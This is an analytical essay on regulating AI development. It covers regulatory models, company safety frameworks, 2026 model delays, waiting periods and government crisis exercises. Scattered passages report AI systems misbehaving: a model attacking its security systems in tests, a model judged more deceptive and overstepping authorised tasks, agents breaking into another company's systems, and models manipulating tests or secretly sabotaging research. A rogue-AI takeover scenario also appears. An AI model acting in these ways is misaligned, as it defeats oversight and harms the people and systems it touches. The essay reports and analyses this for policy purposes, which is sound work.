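Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the regulator knows how people will learn about the danger. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024, revised 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a company develops a technology in steps it can't undo. More development is better if the technology is safe and worse if it is dangerous. The company learns at least as much as the regulator and may keep what it learns to itself. It is also more willing to take risks than the regulator, for instance because it doesn't bear all the harm. The regulator uses maximin reasoning to look for the rule with the best guaranteed expected result, whatever the company's knowledge and preferences turn out to be.

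The best rule is an "adaptive sandbox". The company can develop the technology without paying extra tax until it reaches a limit, where it must stop. The limit is the level at which the regulator would stop if it controlled development itself and had only its own information. The regulator adjusts the limit as that information changes.

No rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own best choice, because the company might learn nothing that the regulator doesn't know. The sandbox guarantees at least that result, because the company's private knowledge can only improve on it. If the company develops all the way to the limit, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops earlier, any reason good enough to stop a company that likes risk would also be good enough for the regulator.

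An invented example shows what can happen without the limit. Developing a technology to level x is worth x if it is safe and −x² if it is dangerous, and everyone starts out 80% confident that it is safe. The regulator maximises 0.8x − 0.2x², so it would stop at level 2, where its expected value is 0.8. The company bears only half the harm, so it maximises 0.8x − 0.1x² and stops at level 4, where the regulator's expected value is zero.

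Suppose the company runs tests as it goes past level 4, and each test it passes makes it slightly more confident that the technology is safe. If it is still going, it is 90% confident at level 9, 95% at level 19 and 99% at level 99. At each point, it is just confident enough to justify having gone that far. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that it is the worst way for a company to learn. A regulator with the same evidence would have stopped at half the level. If the technology is dangerous, the company has a 44% chance of reaching level 9 before a test reveals the danger, and a 4% chance of reaching level 99, where the harm is 9,801.

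The table gives the regulator's expected score when the company learns like this. The tax of 0.4 per level is just enough to make the company stop at level 2 if it learns nothing. The tests in that column are again just good enough to make the company continue.

| Highest level the technology can reach | No rule | Tax of 0.4 per level | Hard limit at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
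| 9 | −4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 19 | −12 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| 99 | −76 | −13.3 | 0.8 |

Without a rule, the regulator would be better off if the company learned nothing, because the company would then stop at level 4. A higher tax would help, but it would have to be at least 0.5 if the company bears half the harm and at least 0.9 if it bears a tenth. A tax of 1 would take away the whole gain from a safe technology, so nobody would develop one. A regulator that doesn't know how much of the harm the company bears therefore can't find one tax rate that works in every case.

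Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a general version of this. Without a hard limit, the regulator's possible loss is unbounded if the harm from a dangerous technology becomes infinitely larger than the benefit from a safe one as development continues. Their numerical illustration uses the same kind of utility function as Weitzman's theorem. If extinction counted as a finite loss, the loss from a bad rule would also be finite, though perhaps still very large.

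The guarantee sacrifices a lot of expected value when the company has good information. If the company in the example learned the truth immediately, development up to level 99 would have an expected score of 79, compared with 1.6 under the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that a regulator that learns quickly will soon raise the limit, and that if it learns slowly, other rules expose it to huge losses. They also show that a regulator with sufficiently spread-out beliefs about the company would impose a hard limit even if it maximised expected value. However, this shows only that some limit is best, and that limit could be much higher than the one that gives the best guarantee.

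The rule also doesn't protect against the regulator's mistakes. The example's 20% chance of danger matches the median forecast of the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk. If the regulator used the sceptics' 0.12%, the limit would be 416 instead of 2.

### What "robust", "dominant" and "time-consistent" mean

A rule is robust in this model if no other rule guarantees a better result across everything the company might know or want. Many rules are robust in this sense. They all set the same hard limit on development, but some also reward the company for developing the technology up to that limit.

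The sandbox is dominant, meaning it does at least as well as these other rules in every case and better in some. This comparison leaves out rules that alternate between rewards and penalties. Rewards do worse because they make the company less willing to stop when it gets bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this helps explain the disappointing results of some sandboxes for new financial products. They cite a legal review that found regulators had become "cheerleaders" for the companies they admitted.

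A time-consistent rule is one that the regulator never has a good reason to abandon partway through. If the company stops early, the regulator can infer that it would have stopped too if it were making the decision itself, so it has no reason to pay the company to continue. If the company reaches the limit and reports that its tests went well, the regulator can't tell whether the evidence is strong or just good enough to satisfy a company that likes risk, so it keeps the limit. This argument assumes that the regulator cares only about the results, so it doesn't show that a regulator under political pressure would keep to the rule.

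American drug trials work in a similar way. More people receive the drug in each phase, the company can abandon the trial at any time, and the regulator can stop it between phases. Drug regulators can learn a lot from each phase, but Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that AI regulators will learn as much by default.

### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also favour limits over taxes, but for a different reason. In their model, developers and the regulator see the same test results, but developers start out more optimistic, and the regulator can't observe what a developer believes. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model instead has the company and the regulator start with the same beliefs.

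The best policy has two stages. First, the regulator allows full release if the expected benefit to users is greater than the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, it allows only a test with a limited number of users. After the test, it repeats the comparison using the new evidence and either approves the system or requires the developer to withdraw it.

The regulator also chooses the size of the test. A larger test is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm. An unregulated developer would often skip the test or run it on too many people, because it overlooks most of the harm to others. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer choosing to test first. The example shows that companies sometimes limit themselves voluntarily, but the limits they choose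 may still be wrong.

### Taxes when developers and regulators disagree

Suppose that releasing an AI system would bring benefits of 10 but might cause harm of 100. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20%, so it wants to prevent the release because the expected harm of 20 exceeds the benefits. The developer thinks the chance is 5%. If the law makes the developer pay for any harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay only 5 and releases the system. The same law would prevent the release if the developer agreed with the regulator's 20%.

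Making a company pay for harm after it happens works even less well if the harm is greater than the company can pay, and nobody could collect the payment after human extinction.

The regulator could instead charge 20 in advance, based on its own estimate. That would prevent this release, but a tax is harder to set for a test. The number of people a developer wants to include depends on the ratio of the test's expected usefulness to its cost. In one version of the model, a developer who thinks this ratio is twice as high wants a test four times as large. A single tax rate can therefore get the size right on average but wrong for most developers. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because they would pay less tax if they pretended to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem, since the optimistic developers would all choose a test of exactly that size.

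A tax that confiscated all revenue above the limit would have the same effect, so the important difference is between a gradual price and a fixed ceiling. Guerreiro and colleagues think making developers pay for harm after it happens works well when courts can enforce payment and developers know much more than regulators but mostly agree with them about the risks. There is plainly no such agreement about advanced AI.

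Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs. If the developers are right instead, a rule chosen this way keeps useful products off the market. The model shows how a regulator can act on its judgement but gives no reason to think that the judgement is correct.

### When the assumptions fail

Competition between companies in one country causes little difficulty for Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit. It makes the industry act like a single, more reckless company, and the limit doesn't depend on how reckless the company is. Having several regulators is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, a government that counted all the benefits of its technology but only half the harm, because the rest fell on foreigners, would set the limit at level 4 instead of 2. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri describes how countries and companies can act strategically to protect their interests when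 governments write AI rules. Limits may still work better than taxes within each country, but the limits countries choose could be too high for the world as a whole.

Enforcement is just as important. If the limit at level 2 has a 90% chance of holding and the company otherwise continues to level 99, the regulator's expected score falls from 0.8 to −6.9. The limit is still worthwhile, since the score without it is −76, but the guarantee no longer holds. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that where companies may get around the rules, regulators should prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it. This is good advice for fraud or cyberattacks but little help against extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman's ban on certain uses would also be hard to enforce once people could run a general-purpose system privately.

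The models also treat testing as fairly safe. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the harm from a test is proportional to the number of users, so a very small test is almost harmless. That isn't true of a system that could escape human control during a test with ten people. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote computer scientists who expect safety tests of sufficiently capable systems to be "either dangerous or uninformative". If tests are dangerous, the regulator has to decide whether to allow a test the same way it would decide on a release. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit works better here, because it can stop a company from building the system. If tests are uninformative and there is no other way to learn, waiting for information has no value, and the regulator can only compare going ahead with refusing.

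Guerreiro and colleagues say that if a release is irreversible, the regulator should allow or forbid it without testing first. But they model irreversibility by giving no weight to the second period, which automatically makes testing worthless. If developers can undo a small test but not a full release, Arrow and Fisher's argument implies that testing first is more valuable.

A foreign rival can remove the benefit of waiting altogether. Suppose that while the government waits to decide about its forest, a neighbour might clear it and keep everything. Waiting is better than clearing immediately only if the chance of this is below 12%. The case for speed is weaker for AI, because the country that hurries may build a dangerous system itself. The extent of the race is also disputed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China isn't really a race and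 isn't worth running.

If a rival would keep developing AI regardless, Acemoglu and Lensman's advice is the easiest to defend, because a country can keep AI out of its most dangerous domestic uses without necessarily slowing development. A strict limit on development is much harder to defend unless the rival accepts one too.

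## AI development plans with stopping points

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator moves its limit as it learns more about the danger. Leading AI companies already publish plans that work somewhat like this, except that each company sets its own limit and decides when it has reached that limit. These plans, known as safety frameworks, list dangerous abilities that a new model might have and the precautions the company will take if it finds them. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months with broadly similar ones, according to Anthropic (2026).

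### How the frameworks work

In adaptive planning, the abilities are called signposts, and the levels at which the company has to act are called triggers. The table describes the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the part of OpenAI's framework that the company applied to its GPT-6 Astra model, as set out in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
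|---|---|---|
| What the company monitors | Help with chemical and biological weapons, the chance of sabotage by the AI itself, automation of research | Hacking ability |
| Example of a trigger | AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost | AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help |
| Response | Stronger safeguards, a published risk report and, in some circumstances, delay | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
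| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company |

If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals already pose similar dangers, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but can't block Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic has to use them only if the trust asks, or if a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the public risk report leaves out important information.

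The threshold for automating research shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. A model can also pass it by compressing two years of normal AI progress into one. In November, the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But Anthropic's threshold also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. If AI doubled the company's speed while other sources of progress declined enough to cancel the gain, the overall pace would stay the same and the threshold wouldn't be met.

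Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. The threshold is a sensible definition of runaway progress, but a less sensible warning of it. Anthropic says it is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. London's flood planners, by contrast, set their triggers decades before the point at which the defences would fail. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may make sense.

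### What became of Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a preset level of ability. If the company couldn't provide them in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic loosened the details over the next two years. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It also allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three, because frequent testing had left too little time to develop better tests. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now triggered only further testing instead of stricter safeguards. In May 2025, when Anthropic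 first activated its stricter safeguards, it decided that they didn't have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level came from the large number of people using the model, not from theft.

These changes could all be reasonable responses to experience. The February 2026 rewrite went further and removed Anthropic's promise to pause even if other companies did not. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", citing heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

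Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were ambiguous, so it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. Governments had moved slowly. And some safeguards needed for more capable models may be impossible for one company to build alone. For example, a RAND report found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

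In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite defends it by pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. The employee also admits that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

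The critics have the stronger argument. An adaptive plan should change when the evidence changes, and London's planners have moved several deadlines, but they kept the required heights of the defences fixed. Anthropic changed how it would respond to a warning, mainly because of its competitors' behaviour rather than evidence that the models were less dangerous than it had thought.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that passes the threshold for automating AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they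 are.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a reckless rival, which is when the pressure to continue is strongest. That situation resembles the one shown in the earlier table where the stop fails. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it would decide at the time, using its own judgement.

The new policy also relies on nonbinding public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to look for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Published goals can evidently speed up safety work, though meeting one is easier than giving up a profitable model.

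### Stops in 2026

Companies held back several models in 2026. In April Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software, according to Scientific American. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own systems. The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

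OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in the summer, after AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into another company's systems. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

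On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached the critical level, but that the new safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited group of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

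OpenAI itself detected the danger, chose the remedy and judged that the remedy had worked, though it did publish some of its evidence. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests designed to tempt it, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of hacking requests disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier model. It failed to refuse the rest, although OpenAI has other layers of protection.

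Astra's delay is evidence that a company will sometimes stop before its main rival does, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

OpenAI also began to require an alignment check before its own staff could use such models, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Alignment is how closely an AI pursues the goals its developers intend. A later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and OpenAI shelved its planned October release. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing a Wall Street Journal account that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2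 Astra, in November. Giving up on the release of a finished model is more impressive than delaying one to add safeguards, but OpenAI lost only a month or two because the successor followed so soon.

In its most recent delay, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November and said that no incident had triggered it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own employees' use of one model.

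It is hard to estimate how much the delay set Anthropic back. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work. The company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Its shares rose by about 8% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to do much harm. The delay may not have slowed AI much either. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this is probably a slight underestimate. Companies have therefore shown that they will accept short stops that do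 them little harm, which is weak evidence that they would accept a long one.

### Waiting before AI improves AI

Most proposals for slower development would trust the companies less. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, doesn't specify how slow development should be. Dean Ball, who signed it, says that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). They expect AI to accelerate sharply and want to limit the acceleration.

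Amodei's November plan for US legislation would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

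The blog post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer should use each saved version of a model only for safety testing for a set number of days. Filing a digital fingerprint of the version with an auditor would clearly mark the start of this period. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as when the new model is needed to stop a harmful one.

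A fixed wait is easier to verify than a capability threshold, because anyone with access to the records can count the days. But it seems to slow the overall pace only modestly. The estimates below aren't independent, because they all come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The last column is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

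| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

(Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.) The effect is small because researchers can keep using the best model whose wait is already over, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

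Amodei had hoped that pacing could provide an extra year or two. At the 60-day case's rate of 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the rate falls as the wait grows: it was 2.6 in the 14-day case.

How much a four-month delay would improve safety depends on the speed of safety research. If the risk falls by 10% a year, as Bostrom assumes, a 126-day delay would lower a 20% risk to 19.3%. If it falls by 70% a year, the rate he imagines just after a dangerous system first exists, the same delay would lower the risk to 13.2%. A delay is therefore much more useful if companies use it to test the new model than if it merely postpones the whole schedule.

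### Banning superintelligence or preparing to regulate it

The Sanders–Casar bill would put the trigger into law and make the response permanent. It would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine argued in November 2026 that the precursor ban would criminalise today's AI. If that is right, the law would have no warning stage, because developers would already be past the limit. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would still have to decide which uses of AI in building AI to ban, since companies already use it for routine parts of that work.

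*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) favors building the government's capacity to regulate AI later over imposing strict rules now. It assumes that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that such a powerful technology will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. It therefore recommends that governments hire experts, arrange access to information from AI companies, and give regulators flexible powers before anyone knows which rules are necessary.

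Their case rests partly on past failures to predict technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also doubt that a strict precautionary rule would help, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research and AI might prevent other catastrophes.

This approach resembles London's decision to reserve land for several possible barriers, and it is sensible even for people who disagree about the danger. But Winter and Bullock overstate the case for spending when they say that a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify almost any realistic amount. That follows only if the impact would be large. Spending heavily for a 5% chance of a trivial improvement could easily be a waste of money.

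A more serious weakness is that their plan doesn't specify what evidence would make a government stop preparing and start restricting AI. They say substantive regulation could become necessary if dangerous AI is imminent and severe risks are appearing. Without an agreed trigger, even a government with excellent information could wait too long. And if institutions take years to build, the plan has to begin well before the danger does, and some forecasters think it is too late for that.

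### Objections to slowing down

According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Scientific American reports a similar suspicion about Anthropic's earlier call for a pause, which came days after the company confidentially filed to go public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

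Some parts of Amodei's plan fit this explanation poorly. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. Neither position would obviously help an established company. The objection is stronger against the government's power to block a model, because a well-connected company might be able to influence decisions about its rivals. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, though its effectiveness would depend on the details.

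Another objection is that people might never restart AI development after stopping it. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that rapid progress depends on an enormous wave of investment, which a pause would probably end. AI would then advance only through the slow improvement of computer chips. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, partly because people would go on dying without it.

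If this is correct, Arrow and Fisher's argument against irreversible steps applies to a halt as well as to superintelligence. But the claim that investment wouldn't return is speculative. AI companies already earn money from products they could keep selling during a pause on stronger models, and the reaction to Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that investors can tolerate short pauses. The objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a 60-day wait.

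The most common argument against slowing down is competition from rivals. Amodei partly accepts this argument, so he rejects a halt and wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking its cooperation on safety. But he thinks the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### Why some people think only a halt is safe

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He originally thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but the 14-day wait made him revise this to 85. "You need to stop the car!" he writes. Over six more generations of models, 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

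The comparison is fair if nobody can detect the dangers in advance. But if tests reveal some of them, slowing down gives people more time to react, and the argument for stopping depends on how much the tests miss.

Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

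Lifland's plan is also adaptive, but it stops development first and resumes it only if negotiation fails or researchers become highly confident that they can build such AI safely. Under Amodei's plan, development continues unless the evidence of danger is strong enough to justify stopping. The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic has sometimes found it to be.

Lifland would also limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Amodei is open to this but prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards, because that rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland answers that judgements about safety will be contested while the science of risk assessment is immature. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, so a cap on it would work better for now, even though it would also hold back companies that had taken more care.

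Some people think there is very little time left to choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, estimates a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. He advises campaigners to focus on the companies and California, and to turn to the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one that led OpenAI to pause.

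### Whether officials could respond in time

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some evidence about how the US government might react to an AI emergency. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at every intellectual task.) In each exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior members of the National Security Council. They receive intelligence about a crisis, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, in which players spent more than 1,400 hours in total.

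*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players first learn of a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they find out that AI agents outside anyone's control are behind it and spreading through the world's computer networks.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they needed to know the source before they could act. But the government had limited access to information about the AI's behaviour, and most of the experts worked for private companies. Many players thought that existing capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be almost impossible by the time they knew the source. They wanted to have secure communications, backup systems for essential services and a detailed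 plan for finding and shutting down infected machines ready before the crisis.

Six runs of another scenario raised similar problems. In it, China announced a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, while an American company claimed to have built it already and asked for government support. Players had no reliable way to check the company's claim.

These exercises are better evidence about what officials would need than about what they would do. RAND wrote the scenarios, and in Robot Insurgency the AI had already spread so widely by the second turn that a poor outcome was nearly unavoidable. Players also knew that their choices would have no real consequences, and they had two hours instead of weeks with a full staff. Smith and colleagues plan to compare policies only after many more runs. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

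Even so, the need to identify the source first is a useful finding because it doesn't depend heavily on how well the players acted. If a stopping plan's only instruction is to "respond to a serious incident", officials will still have to work out what happened, whom to stop and how once the incident has begun.

### Measuring the danger and having the power to stop

An adaptive plan works only if people can measure the danger, get an early warning, act in time and actually stop. Hacking ability comes closest to being measurable, since a model either breaks into a test system or doesn't. But a high score can be misleading. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, and OpenAI then built another from more recently disclosed flaws because it was concerned that a model may have seen the first test's answers during training.

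Biological risk is much harder to measure. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In terms of the earlier inequality, confirming the signal already takes longer than the time between models.

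Any test can miss problems, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This would most undermine tests for the danger Anthropic most needs to detect, an AI that deliberately hides what it would do. Passing a test should therefore count for less as models become more capable, and a plan that allows further development whenever a model passes will become riskier unless the tests improve.

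The hacking incident led OpenAI to change its training within weeks. This supports the optimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who expect smaller disasters to bring protective measures before a larger one. But outsiders could see the incident, and it did limited damage. An AI secretly sabotaging research on its successor might give no early warning.

The time to act is short and may get shorter. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and outside reviewers have 30 days to comment. That could be fast enough at the current pace of progress, but if AI doubled that pace, six months between reports would cover as much change as a year does now. Legislation is likely to be even slower. Democrats have said that AI regulation will be a priority when they take control of Congress in January 2027, which leaves little time if Christiano is right.

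The ability to pause AI development depends on the law and on the US lead over China. No federal law yet requires the waits or gives the government the blocking power that Amodei proposes, so companies can still shorten or abandon a pause. If Sacks is right that the US leads China by six to nine months, the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would use up about half to two-thirds of that lead unless China also slowed down. A 60-day wait is therefore feasible without an agreement, but a pause of the many years that Lifland considers necessary is not.
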